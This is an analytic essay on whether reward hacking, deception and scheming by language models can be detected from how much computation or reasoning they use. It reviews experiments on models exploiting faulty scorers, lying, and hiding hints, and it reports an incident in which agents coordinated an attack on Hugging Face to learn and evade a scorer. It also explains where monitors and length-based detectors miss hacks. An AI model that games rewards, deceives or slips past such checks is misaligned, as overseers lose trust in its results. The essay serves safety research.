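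The result from He and colleagues implies that filler can't replace the serial steps of a written chain of thought. This limits hidden work of this kind, but we can't tell from the limit alone whether a particular piece of misbehaviour would fit within it.

Two programs could write the same 200 dots while only one used them to search, so their token counts would match but their scores would differ. This is a problem for the proportionality assumption. In the TRACE experiments, models that had copied an answer still wrote derivations of ordinary length. De Varda told MIT News that chains of thought often contain errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right, and he suspects that the real computation happens in some form other than language. If he's right, performance could be related to computation without the relation showing up in token counts, and nobody could use that relation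 to set a baseline without a better way to measure computation.

### When exploits count as successes

Measured performance includes any score a program gets through a loophole, so a program can score higher while using less computation. Suppose two programs attempt 100 tasks. Both solve 60 properly, using 5,000 tokens on each, and both fail another 20 after 8,000 tokens each. The remaining 20 tasks have a faulty test. One program fails these too, after 8,000 tokens each, but the other passes them by exploiting the fault, using 500 tokens on each.

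| How the evaluator treats the exploits | Honest program | Exploiting program |
|---|---|---|
| As successes | 60%, 6,200 tokens per task | 80%, 4,700 tokens per task |
| As failures | 60%, 6,200 tokens per task | 60%, 4,700 tokens per task |
| Leaves out the 20 faulty tasks | 75%, 5,750 tokens per task | 75%, 5,750 tokens per task |

Computation seems to fall as performance rises if the exploits count as successes. If they count as failures, the two programs perform equally well, but one looks more efficient. Only the last row shows that the programs are equally good at the tasks they did without exploits.

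Exploits could also distort the result in the opposite direction. If each exploit took 12,000 tokens, the exploiting program would average 7,000 tokens per task and score 80%, which would seem to support the idea that better performance takes more computation.

Comparisons between attempts have the same problem. If a model sometimes remembers the answer to a public test question, its short attempts will be right more often because of memory rather than good reasoning. This could explain some of the advantage of short answers on well-known competition problems, though probably not all of it, since the pattern appears on so many tests. An evaluator could remove the exploits, but would first have to know which successes were exploits, which is what the baseline was supposed to reveal.

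### What remains of the assumption

Across different programs, token counts are not proportional to performance, and no one has yet found a better measure of computation that is. But for one model at one setting, the average number of reasoning tokens usually rises with the difficulty of the task.

This is enough for a modest baseline. An evaluator would have to measure it on the model in question, using tasks of similar difficulty, because it can't be calculated from the score. It would also make sense to compare successful attempts only with each other, because failures tend to run long for reasons unrelated to misbehaviour.

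Such a baseline would be very wide. On the competition problems, R1-32B's longest attempt at each problem averaged 19,233 tokens and its shortest averaged 5,791, a ratio of 3.3. A few thousand extra tokens in a single response would therefore be very weak evidence of misbehaviour. Averaging over many responses would help only if the model misbehaved often enough to shift the average and the evaluator had good reason to think the model was behaving well when they measured the baseline.

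## Does misbehaviour add to the work or replace it?

The view that misbehaviour takes extra computation and the view that it takes less mostly describe different behaviour. The first covers a program that solves the task and also schemes, and the second covers one that copies the answer instead of solving the task. The 2022 argument for extra computation excludes anything that raises a program's score, so it doesn't cover a reward hack that works. TRACE applies only to responses that earned a reward.

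### Four cases

Let U be the computation that a well-behaved program uses on a task. If misbehaviour adds to the work, the program uses

U + M

where M is the hidden activity. This is always more than U. If misbehaviour replaces the work, the program uses

F + E + C

where F is the cost of finding an exploit, E the cost of using it and C the cost of covering it up. This total can be more than U, less or about the same. Here are four cases, with invented token counts, for a task that takes an honest program 5,000 tokens:

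| Case | Task work | Hidden activity | Finding | Using | Covering up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solving | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Solving plus a hidden check | 5,000 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5,200 |
| Copying a leaked answer under a long justification | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 4,900 | 5,000 |
| Laborious exploit | 0 | 0 | 9,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 12,000 |

The hidden check raises the total by 4%, which is too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between runs. The laborious exploit more than doubles it. Copying leaves the total unchanged, because the justification is as long as the solution would have been. Without the justification, the copying program would need only 100 tokens. Similarly, the smallest model that Wang and colleagues trained on code learned to exploit the faulty scorer without writing any reasoning.

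"Covering up" may suggest more intention than there is. The models in those experiments gained nothing from writing convincing derivations, and may have kept writing them because they had already learned to.

TRACE would probably catch only the copying, where the model can give the rewarded answer almost from the start. In the second case, the answer still depends on the task work. In the fourth, the model can't earn the reward until it has found and used the exploit, which takes 11,000 of its 12,000 tokens, so its TRACE score would be low, like that of an honest response.

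### Mixtures

A single response can contain both honest work and an exploit. Wang and colleagues used a scorer that accepted any negative number, which made solving the problem unnecessary. In one response to an algebra problem, one model still worked through a full derivation, then added a minus sign to the result. In another response to the same problem, it tried several pairs of whole numbers, found none that worked and answered −1.

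AI agents also tend to do some honest work before they cheat. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) examined 314 runs that contained reward hacking, drawn from public records of agents on three sets of tasks. The median first attempt at an exploit came 60% of the way through the run, and the median first success came at 76%.

If a program does a share s of the honest work before it turns to an exploit, its total is

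sU + F + E + C

and it saves computation only if F + E + C is less than (1 − s)U. With U at 5,000 tokens and s at 0.6, the exploit would have to cost less than 2,000 tokens.

The figures from Zheng and colleagues don't show whether the agents saved any work. The 60% is a share of the run that took place, and nobody knows how long an honest run would have been. The agents also began looking for weaknesses early on, so they did some of the work of finding the exploit within the first 60%.

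Even copying can take some work. In one of their examples, agents had to identify which telecom records referred to the same customer or company. One agent found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them into the required format. Another built a working method from the data it was supposed to use. Both earned the same reward.

### Exploits that fail

An exploit that fails uses computation without raising the score, so it counts as misbehaviour under the 2022 definition. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) gave agents 20 software projects that would each take a human expert 40 to 400 hours. In 132 of the 1,300 runs it audited, or about 10%, agents submitted work containing a deliberate attempt to bypass the scorer. None of the 132 runs earned a reward. The audit could find only exploits that left traces, so it may have missed others, including some that worked.

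If the scorer had missed one of these exploits, the definition would have excluded it, even though the agent did the same thing. So whether an exploit counts as added work depends partly on the quality of the scorer. As developers repair loopholes, more attempted reward hacking will fit the first view, because agents will use computation on exploits that no longer work. This would help detection only if the attempts used enough computation to be noticeable.

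### Is the exploit easier?

Wang and colleagues tested TRACE's premise, that models hack when the exploit is easier than the task, by making a leaked answer harder to use. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on their mathematics problems, with a hint that either stated the answer or required one, two or three steps of calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 for the answer 12.

With the direct hint, the model earned nearly the maximum reward within a few training steps. Each extra calculation the exploit required delayed the hacking, but all four versions still ended with a reward close to 1.0.

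Wang and colleagues take this as support for their premise. The result does show that the model learned easier exploits faster. But three steps of arithmetic are still much easier than most of the problems, which they had selected to be hard. The exploit was probably easier than solving the problem in every version, so the experiment can't show what happens when the exploit is harder.

The extra calculation also made the hacking easier to detect. A 72-billion-parameter monitor that read the chain of thought caught the hacking when the hint needed more calculation, because the model had to write the calculation out, but did badly when the hint was direct. This suggests that monitors may miss the exploits that need the least calculation, while TRACE may miss those that need the most. The claim about TRACE is a guess, since Wang and colleagues tested only the monitor on these hints.

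In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) varied the difficulty of both the exploit and the task. They had models play word games and puzzles with access to a set of files, some of which contained the solution or revealed a bug in the game. In one experiment, they hid the solution to Wordle, a game of guessing a five-letter word, at six levels of difficulty, ranging from a prompt that gave the file's location to an encrypted file placed among decoys. The models hacked less often as the solution became harder to reach. Two of the five models read the file every time at the easiest level and never at any other.

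In another experiment, Roth and colleagues made the games themselves harder, and most models hacked more. This fits the premise too, but in Wordle the researchers made the game harder by cutting the number of guesses from six to two. That makes honest play much more likely to fail, but doesn't necessarily make it more work.

An exploit can be "easier" than honest work because it takes less computation or because it is more likely to succeed. Training that scores only the outcome directly favours what is more likely to succeed. If honest work earns the reward on 10% of attempts and an exploit earns it on 60%, training will favour the exploit even if it takes twice as many tokens. The amount of computation matters only indirectly, for example because a longer procedure has more places to go wrong or may exceed the length limit.

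In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) give some evidence for this distinction. They trained a small model on mathematics problems, with another language model as the judge. Some judges accepted worthless answers, such as a single opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". These exploits take almost no computation on any problem. The experiment included 12 pairs of training runs that differed only in problem difficulty. In seven pairs, the model learned an exploit on the hard problems but not the easy ones, and the reverse never happened.

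The reason lies in how the training method, GRPO, compares answers. The model writes a group of eight answers to each problem, and training reinforces each one according to how far its reward exceeds the group's average. If the judge accepts a share q of the group, the reinforcement for an accepted answer is

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

If the judge accepts only one of eight answers, that answer gets a training weight of about 2.5, but if it accepts six, each gets about 0.5. On a hard problem, an exploit may be the only accepted answer in its group, so training reinforces it strongly. On an easy problem, it gets no more weight than the honest answers accepted with it.

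*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) also found less hacking with easier training data, in programming tasks. Doubling the training from 400 to 800 steps barely changed the amount of hacking, whereas in the hint experiment the slower versions eventually caught up. A plausible explanation is that honest answers already earned most of the available reward on the easy data, so an exploit could add little.

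### The Hugging Face incident

An exploit can take a lot of computation if honest work has no chance of succeeding. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them communicated on a shared message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

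Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. According to METR, the main motive for the attack seemed to be learning how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

Within hours, the agents had found a general way to produce the required answers. Much of their later effort was due to a mistaken belief that the scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers. As METR understands it, OpenAI hadn't implemented that check, so the cheat would have worked.

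So covering up the exploit probably took far more computation than finding it. According to the 2022 argument, a deceptive program would need extra computation to avoid inspection, and these agents used extra computation to avoid a check that didn't exist. But they did this to get a higher score, and if they had succeeded, the 2022 definition would have excluded all of that computation.

The incident contradicts the idea that reward hacking always takes little computation, but it is consistent with the idea that models turn to exploits that are more likely to succeed than honest work. An agent with an impossible task can't earn the reward honestly, so cheating is more likely to earn it, even if the chance is slim. The computation this took is hard to estimate because OpenAI withheld some of the quantities and a count of messages leaves out the reasoning behind them. It also can't be compared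 with the computation for an honest solution, because no honest program could have solved the impossible tasks.

### Finding an exploit and repeating it

The cost of finding an exploit may arise only once, while the program pays the cost of using it every time. In the fourth case above, finding the exploit takes 9,000 tokens, and using it and covering it up take 3,000. If the same exploit works on later tasks and the program remembers it, the running totals look like this:

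| Tasks completed | Honest program | Exploiting program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 12,000 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 21,000 |
| 5 | 25,000 | 24,000 |
| 20 | 100,000 | 69,000 |

On the first task, the exploiting program uses far more computation than the baseline. On every later task it uses 40% less, and by the fifth task these reductions have offset the extra computation used to find the exploit. An evaluator could therefore see either too much computation or too little from the same exploit, depending on which task they examined.

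Roth and colleagues observed something like this when they let three models play ten games of Wordle in a row and remember the earlier ones. The models often played several games before they first read the hidden solution. After that, they almost always hacked again. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro noted that a decrypted file had worked in the previous game and set out to try the same approach again.

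Agents can also divide the computation for an exploit between them. *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Axios, 2026) reports that in the Hugging Face incident, one agent handed its accumulated work to a successor with more resources as its own computing budget ran down. The successor could start from what the first agent had learned, so the successor's computation alone would understate how much the exploit had taken.

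During training, the cost of discovery can be spread over an enormous number of responses. Lyu and colleagues argue that training can reinforce an exploit only if the model happens to try it and the judge happens to accept it. They multiply these two probabilities by the number of responses in each training step and call the result the exploit's exposure:

exposure = responses per step × chance of trying it × chance of acceptance

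With 256 responses per step, an exploit that the model tries 4% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about six rewards per step. In the 12 main runs where the model learned to exploit the judge, the first exploit it learned was always the one with the highest exposure. In just six of those runs, it was also the exploit the judge accepted most often.

An exploit that takes almost no computation to use can therefore take a lot to find. Before Lyu and colleagues intervened, only 19 of their model's 174,760 responses matched any of the 14 exploits they studied. Even if the judge had accepted every match, the model would have earned about 0.03 rewards per step from them. In the main runs, the model began exploiting the judge after at least 234 rewarded responses. At a constant rate, reaching that number would take more than 8,000 steps, or over two million responses, even for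 an exploit as short as a single bracket. Their runs lasted 300 steps, and the model didn't learn to exploit the judge in any run without help.

Lyu and colleagues provided that help by including the exploits in an earlier stage of training, where each made up between 0.3% and 4% of the examples. The model then learned to exploit the judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems. According to *SimHack* (2026), reinforcement learning can discover rare hacks and rapidly amplify them.

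Information about the environment can also help a model find an exploit, even without a demonstration. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes four models that had trained on invented documents about the environment in which their code would run. During later reinforcement learning, the prompt didn't mention reward hacking, but all four learned to do it. Real training data might contain similar information, and a model that had learned it could need very little computation to find the exploit.

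TRACE works best once a model has already learned the exploit, because the model then needs little reasoning to earn the reward. Wang and colleagues concentrated on loopholes that models learned to exploit during training, and they acknowledge that they didn't fully study models that could already recognise and use a leaked answer beforehand. If the starting model sometimes hacks, its average TRACE score is higher, which raises the baseline that the trained model has to exceed. They suggest setting the baseline on a small set of problems that the developers believe have no loopholes.

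## How much extra computation does deception take?

The 200-token length of the hidden check in the earlier comparison was invented. A better estimate could come from working out what a deceptive program has to compute, or from counting the tokens that models produce when they lie. The two methods give very different answers, partly because they measure different things.

### What a deceptive program has to work out

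Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of reasoning that a deceptive program may need and an honest one doesn't. A deceptive program has to work out from its long-term goals that it should do well in training. It also has to check whether the time has come to escape or seize control. Finally, it may undermine its developers while they still control it, for example by putting hidden flaws into the code it writes, and it then needs computation both for the sabotage and for avoiding detection.

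The people most worried about deceptive programs tend to expect deception to be easy. In their view, a program only has to work out that it will achieve more of its goals if it avoids modification now and gains power later. A sophisticated program could easily tell real opportunities from traps. Supervision may be so weak that sabotage is easy to hide, and the program can refrain from sabotage where it would be hard to hide.

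Carlsmith finds this plausible for the decision, less so for the checking and least of all for sabotage. He compares the checking to planning a coup in a police state, where the police control much of what you hear and keep trying to trick you into acting. The program would have to check very carefully, which would leave less computation for its task, and training may penalise it for that. It could instead wait for an opportunity too obvious to need much checking, like the factoring of RSA-2048 in the April 2022 essay. But Carlsmith points out that the program may do a lot of work that helps people contain it before such an opportunity arises.

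Sabotage takes more computation than only pretending to be loyal, because a program that sabotages can't behave just like an honest one. A spy in the Manhattan Project who only pretends to be loyal can do exactly what a loyal employee does, but a saboteur can't. Deception also means making up details that an honest person could just remember. Someone innocent of a murder can recall what they did that night, while the murderer has to make up a story and keep it consistent.

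The amount of extra computation depends on who the program has to deceive. An adult needs little effort to bluff children in a game, and deception might similarly take less computation as programs become more capable than their supervisors. A program can also avoid most of the extra computation by not sabotaging anything, which makes it less dangerous in the meantime but harder to detect from its computation.

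### Ten steps in ten thousand

Carlsmith gives a rough estimate for the decision alone. He imagines a network with 1,000 layers that can carry out fewer than 10,000 serial steps on each input. He assumes that deciding to do well in training takes at least ten steps, and that the program can't start pursuing reward until it has finished. The decision then uses about

10 / 10,000 = 0.1%

of the computation that could have gone into the task.

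He compares this with the advantage that a deceptive program might get from a simpler goal. He assumes that a trillion-parameter model needs at most a million parameters, or 0.0001% of its total, to represent a concept like honesty, so a program that didn't need the concept would save at most that many. The share of computation lost is a thousand times the share of parameters saved, so he guesses that training would favour the honest program. In some other calculations, he estimates the saving at only about 100 parameters, which would make the gap far larger.

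The comparison assumes that a given percentage of computation is worth as much as that percentage of parameters. This is the same exchange-rate problem as in the April 2022 essay. Carlsmith argues that parameters would have to count about a thousand times more in training to reverse the result, and he sees no reason to expect that.

Another assumption is that the task can use every available step. If the task needs only 6,000 of the 10,000 steps, the program can use ten of the rest for its decision and do the task just as well. The program might also make the decision in parallel with useful work, as Carlsmith acknowledges. The language models studied so far seem to underuse much of their depth, so a single pass may often have room for ten extra steps.

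The estimate also depends on how often the program makes the decision. Carlsmith's network processes each input once, but a reasoning model makes a new pass for every token. Suppose it writes 3,000 tokens, with 10,000 steps in each pass. If it decides only once, the ten steps are about 0.00003% of the 30 million total. That is less than the 0.0001% saved in parameters, so the same comparison would favour the deceptive program. The two shares are equal at 1,000 tokens. Storing the conclusion would reduce the extra computation further. Carlsmith warns that he doesn't know how his estimate applies to models with recurrent processing or memory.

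Carlsmith also considers whether deception might worsen a program's performance instead of requiring more computation. If two equally intelligent people stacked bricks for a million years, one because he loved it and the other because he would be paid at the end, the first might be better at it, since all his tastes and habits would be about bricks. A deceptive program might likewise do slightly worse than an honest one with the same amount of computation. Carlsmith calls this argument speculative and gives it little weight.

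Carlsmith thinks all these differences are small enough that they could easily be "in the noise". Training will select against a program that wastes 0.1% of its computation only if the optimisation is strong enough to respond to such a small difference. Developers' choices about how much written reasoning to allow, or how early to stop training, could easily matter more.

An evaluator would also struggle to detect such a small difference from the length of a model's responses. Suppose response length typically varies by 30% around the average across a set of tasks, and deception adds 0.1%. The evaluator would need about 720,000 responses from each of the two programs, one honest and one deceptive, for the difference to be twice its standard error. This estimate assumes that the extra reasoning appears as tokens, but ten extra steps inside a forward pass would not make the response any longer.

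### Models told to lie

The idea that lying takes extra effort comes from psychology, where researchers use response time as a rough measure of mental effort. A liar has to recall the truth, hold it back and say something else. *Lying takes time* (2017), by Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, combined the results of earlier experiments and found support for this account, though the results varied widely. *Memory‐Based Deception Detection* describes that analysis as covering 114 studies and 3,307 participants, with large differences in response time. Differences that are large by statistical standards can still be short. In *When deception becomes easy*, lies took an average of 1,467 milliseconds and truths took 1,387, a difference of about 6%. *Lying takes time* also included an analysis of 17 studies, which found that people can use countermeasures to defeat tests based on response time.

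In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to language models, measuring reasoning tokens instead of response time. They wrote 210 four-option multiple-choice questions. Analytic questions asked the model to apply a stated rule, descriptive questions asked about facts, such as how most people define fraud, and normative questions asked what someone ought to do. The model answered each question under three instructions: to play someone who always tells the truth, someone who always says what is false, or someone who speaks without caring whether what they say is true. The researchers repeated the whole set many times with three models and kept 11 to 20 complete rounds for each.

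All three models wrote least when they were told to be truthful:

| Model | Truthful compared with lying | Truthful compared with indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-e4b | 10.3% fewer tokens | 9.4% fewer tokens |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.9% fewer tokens | 51.8% fewer tokens |
| Qwen-3.5-9b | 68.0% fewer tokens | 75.3% fewer tokens |

Gemma used about 1.1 times as many tokens when lying as when answering truthfully, GPT-OSS twice as many and Qwen three times as many. These figures compare geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very long responses.

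The figure for Gemma leaves out responses with no reasoning. Gemma skipped its reasoning in 28.4% of cases when told to be truthful, but in only 5.8% when told to lie. If the skipped cases are counted as zero, a rough calculation shows that its reasoning was on average nearly 1.5 times as long for lies as for truthful answers.

Gemma's results also depended on the type of question:

| Question type | Lying compared with truthful | Indifferent compared with truthful |
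|---|---|---|
| Analytic | 22.7% more tokens | 5.2% more tokens |
| Descriptive | No significant difference | 7.9% more tokens |
| Normative | 11.3% more tokens | 18.7% more tokens |

Morales and colleagues suggest that the descriptive questions took too few steps for a difference to emerge. For GPT-OSS, lying roughly doubled the number of tokens on all three types of question, from 1.92 times as many on moral questions about rights and autonomy to 2.29 times as many on questions with no moral content. For Qwen, the statistical models that included question type didn't fit reliably, so there is no comparable breakdown.

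This method is appealing because it doesn't require anyone to read the reasoning. Even an outsider who can't see the token count might be able to estimate it from the response time. The rank correlation between response time and reasoning tokens was above 0.97 for the two models that ran on the researchers' own machines and 0.78 for GPT-OSS, which they used over the internet.

### What the extra tokens were for

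The most natural explanation is that a liar has to find the right answer and then avoid it. Some of the reasoning looks like this. In one response, GPT-OSS identified D as correct, noted that a liar couldn't choose it, listed the other three options and picked A. Choosing among several false answers also takes some work, and models sometimes ranked them or looked for the most convincing one. *Telling Lies* (Williams, Bott and colleagues, 2013) found a similar effect in people, whose extra time for lying grew when they could choose between more than one lie.

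But honest tasks can also require a model to find and avoid the answer. A model asked to name any option except the correct one would have to take the same steps without misleading anybody. Morales and colleagues didn't include an honest task like this. It would be a useful control, because any remaining difference in computation would be better evidence that lying itself takes extra computation.

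The instruction to be indifferent to the truth was the closest thing to a control. Morales and colleagues predicted that it would produce the fewest tokens, since an indifferent speaker doesn't need to know the right answer. Instead, it always produced more tokens than the truthful instruction, and for Qwen it produced 29.4% more than lying did.

The accuracy of the indifferent answers makes it harder to attribute the extra length to falsehood. Random choices would have been right 25% of the time, but Gemma was right 11.9% of the time, Qwen 41.2% and GPT-OSS 76.1%. So GPT-OSS gave mostly correct answers under this instruction and still wrote twice as much as when it was told to be truthful. If its correct answers had been no longer than usual, the remaining 24% would have had to be several times as long to double the total. It's much more likely that the instruction itself made the model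 write more.

Morales and colleagues recognise this possibility. Asking a model to play a liar or an indifferent speaker is stranger than asking it to tell the truth, and the models' outputs sometimes discussed what the role required. Qwen's output raised the possibility that the instruction was a test of its safety rules. The models' training to be honest and helpful may also have conflicted with the role. In the indifferent condition, the prompt also told the model to think carefully about every question, which contradicted the role. GPT-OSS used tokens trying to resolve this contradiction.

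The researchers also excluded answers that broke the instruction. The models almost never gave a wrong answer when told to be truthful, but they gave the right answer in 2.5% to 3.7% of the cases where they were told to lie. If these slips were short, leaving them out would exaggerate how much extra computation lying takes. For example, if each were a tenth as long as a normal lie, including them would reduce the ratio for GPT-OSS only from 2.04 to 1.92, but it would reduce Gemma's from 1.11 to 1.02. The exclusions therefore can't explain the large differences, though they could in principle explain most of the smallest one.

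### From instructed lies to learned deception

A deceptive program of the kind Carlsmith describes would probably give the right answers in training, so its answers alone would make it look more like the truthful condition than the lying one. Its extra reasoning would go into deciding to behave well and checking for opportunities to misbehave, and the experiment tested neither.

A model whose deceptive aims came from training would also have no strange role to interpret, and deceiving people might not conflict with its other tendencies. Morales and colleagues accept that being untruthful might take little effort for a model without honesty training. Similarly, Williams and colleagues found a larger gap between people's lies and truths when they told participants to lie than when participants chose to.

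A doubling on short multiple-choice questions also doesn't imply a doubling on a long programming task. If a model needs 100 extra tokens to work out how to play a liar, that doubles the length of a 100-token response but adds only 2% to a 5,000-token one. Some of the extra computation may grow with the task, though, since Gemma's gap was widest on the analytic questions, where it had to reason through more steps.

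Results from instructed lying could also be too low an estimate of the extra computation deception takes. A liar who answers a multiple-choice question only has to pick a letter, without keeping a story consistent or answering follow-up questions, so the experiment leaves out much of what Carlsmith expects to make sabotage computationally demanding.

Models that lie without being told to are a closer comparison. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had 18 models play a game. In the main version, the model secretly chose A or B, then sent a message to the other player, who chose next. The model won if the two choices matched and lost otherwise, so it could gain by misstating its choice. Taylor and Bergen told the model to earn as many points as possible but didn't mention lying.

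Every model misstated its choice in at least some versions of the game. Eleven did so significantly less often when the other player had already chosen and a lie could no longer help. Taylor and Bergen found that the four reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-120B, wrote significantly more words of reasoning before misleading messages than before accurate ones. After adjusting for the length of the reasoning, they found only mixed evidence that the models used words such as "trick" or "pretend" more often before misleading messages.

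This is better evidence than instructed lying, because nobody told the models to lie. But it doesn't establish that the lie caused the extra reasoning. A model that reasons for longer about the game may be more likely to find that lying could be advantageous. Two of the models had closely related versions without reasoning training, and in both cases the reasoning version misstated its choice substantially more often. Taylor and Bergen suggest another explanation, which is that training to be honest conflicts with training to reason well, and that the model writes more while it resolves the conflict. They did this analysis after seeing the main results and say that more work is needed to establish the role of the reasoning.

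The result doesn't hold for every measure of length either. Morales and colleagues mention a 2024 hackathon project in which GPT-3.5-turbo wrote fewer tokens when it was deceptive. That model doesn't reason before it answers, so the project could count only the tokens in its answers. So a deceptive answer may be shorter than an honest one even if it takes more reasoning to prepare.

### Reasoning that leaves something out

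A model can also mislead people about how it reached an answer. Researchers call a chain of thought unfaithful if it omits information that influenced the answer, such as a hint in the prompt. Unfaithful chains of thought are longer than faithful ones, according to Morales and colleagues, who cite Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that proposed the deep-thinking ratio.

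This fits the idea that a cover story takes extra work, but question difficulty could also explain it. Token counts tend to rise with difficulty, and a model might also rely more on a hint when a question is hard. The TRACE experiments are a counterexample, because length didn't separate the models that hid their use of a leaked answer from the honest ones.

Giving a model more room to reason can make its reasoning less faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes some yes-or-no questions that a model refused to answer because it lacked the information. With a budget of 64,000 tokens, the model wrote a longer chain of thought and invented reasons to answer yes or no. In these cases, the extra length came from the larger budget rather than from hiding something the model already knew.

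### When researchers choose the length

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) varied how much models reasoned before choosing between an honest and a deceptive option in everyday dilemmas. The honest option always involved a loss. In one dilemma, a manager praises you for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost you a pay rise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The models either answered at once or reasoned first, for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences or with no set length.

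The models favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they answered at once. Reasoning made all the model families more honest, and longer reasoning generally had a stronger effect. The exception was Gemini 3 Flash, a model trained to reason. It also became more honest when it reasoned, but raising the reasoning level from low to medium or high made almost no difference.

At first sight, this contradicts the token counts. Lies came with longer reasoning in the experiments by Morales and colleagues and by Taylor and Bergen, whereas here longer reasoning led to fewer deceptive answers. But an imposed length shows what extra reasoning does to an answer, while a freely chosen length shows which answers come with more reasoning. Both results could be true of the same model, as in this invented example:

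| Who chooses the length | Deceptive answers | Average length, deceptive | Average length, honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 20 in 100 | 900 tokens | 600 tokens |
| The researcher | 12 in 100 | 1,200 tokens | 1,200 tokens |

In the first row, a long response is a sign of deception. In the second row, extra reasoning has made the model more honest, but an evaluator can no longer learn anything from length because every response is equally long. Similarly, according to *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?* (2018), giving people extra mental work narrowed the gap in response time between lies and truths by slowing the truthful answers.

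Yuan and colleagues doubt that better arguments alone made the models more honest. They had Gemini 3 Flash read a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's reasoning, cut off before it revealed the decision, and predict what Gemma would choose. Gemini was right about 97% of the time when Gemma went on to choose honesty, but only 53% of the time when Gemma chose deception, barely better than chance. The reasoning before deceptive choices averaged nearly 1,000 words and often read like a balanced list of pros and cons. Sometimes the instruction to reason alone changed the answer, before the model had written any reasoning.

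Their explanation is that deceptive answers are less stable. When they reworded a dilemma, sampled a new response or added random noise to the model's internal state, deceptive answers changed to honest ones much more often than the reverse. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, they also took pairs of responses that had reached the same answer and moved gradually from the internal state of one to that of the other. The model's confidence in the answer fell below 50% on 31 of 192 paths between deceptive responses, but on none between honest ones. They conclude that honest answers occupy a larger region of the model's internal space, so a model that keeps reasoning is more likely to end up there.

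In cases where reasoning had changed the model's original choice, they also forced an answer after every sentence, much as TRACE does at its cutoff points. Deceptive answers appeared later than honest ones and took longer to settle, which is the opposite of the pattern TRACE is meant to detect. An evaluator who treated early answers as suspicious would tend to miss this kind of deception. The total length wouldn't necessarily reveal it either, because the models usually settled on an answer long before they stopped writing.

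The models in this study only recommended deception to someone else, and Yuan and colleagues accept that a model might act differently under pressure. They also leave open whether deceptive answers are unstable because of instruction-following training. If they are, a program that had learned to deceive during training might reach stable deceptive answers with no more reasoning than these models need to reach honest ones.

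## Telling misbehaviour from a harder task

Honest programs often compute unusual amounts because tasks vary in difficulty. A model may give a long response because it is deceiving someone or because the problem is hard, and it may answer early because it has a leaked solution or because the problem is easy. An unusual amount of computation is evidence of misbehaviour only to the extent that it is more likely when a program misbehaves than when it behaves well.

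### How often an alarm is right

Suppose a model writes 10,000 responses and 1% of them are hacked. A detector catches 80% of the hacked responses but also flags 10% of the honest ones. Now suppose the evaluator compares each response only with others of similar difficulty, and this cuts the false alarms to 1%:

| False alarm rate | Hacked responses flagged | Honest responses flagged | Chance that a flagged response is hacked |
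|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 of 100 | 990 of 9,900 | About 7% |
| 1% | 80 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | About 45% |

The same calculation is simpler in odds:

odds after the alarm = odds before × (share of hacked responses flagged / share of honest responses flagged)

The odds start at 1 to 99. The first detector multiplies them by 8 and the second by 80.

Difficulty alone could easily produce a false alarm rate of 10%. Suppose the detector flags every response over 10,000 tokens, and one task in ten is hard. If honest responses exceed that limit on 55% of the hard tasks and 5% of the others, the overall rate is 10%, and more than half of the false alarms come from the hard tasks. With a separate, higher limit for hard tasks, the detector would avoid most of the false alarms on them, but it would probably also miss some hacked responses, so the constant 80% in the example is optimistic.

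The result also depends on how common hacking is, which varies widely between tests. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave AI agents machine learning tasks with planted shortcuts and judged 57.1% of runs to be reward hacking. At that rate, even the detector with 10% false alarms would be right about 91% of the time.

### Harder tasks, more hacking

Difficulty would be easier to correct for if models hacked equally often on easy and hard tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* suggests that they don't. It gave 13 models a command line, a set of files and practical work such as cleaning data or searching logs. In one version, the agents had to do several steps in order, each building on the files from the step before:

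| Steps in the chain | Share of chains with an exploit |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Moderately higher |
| 5 | Much higher, averaging 8.1% |
| 6 or 7 | Level or slightly lower |

Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* attributes the jump at five steps to how the steps are graded. In the first four, an agent can check its own work, for example by counting rows. The fifth is the first step that the grader checks against something the agent can't see, such as a hidden part of the data. The agent has to submit work without knowing whether it will pass, so a shortcut becomes more attractive. The jump appeared in all four families of tasks, which fits this explanation. If it's right, uncertainty about the grade matters as well as the amount of work.

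Longer chains also give an agent more chances to cheat. If every step carried a 1.7% chance of an exploit, about 8% of five-step chains would contain one, compared with 3% of two-step chains and 11% of seven-step chains. The measured rates don't follow that smooth curve, but they come from only five chains of each length for each of 13 models, or 65 chains per length. For five-step chains, 8.1% is about five of the 65, so a few different outcomes could have changed the shape of the curve.

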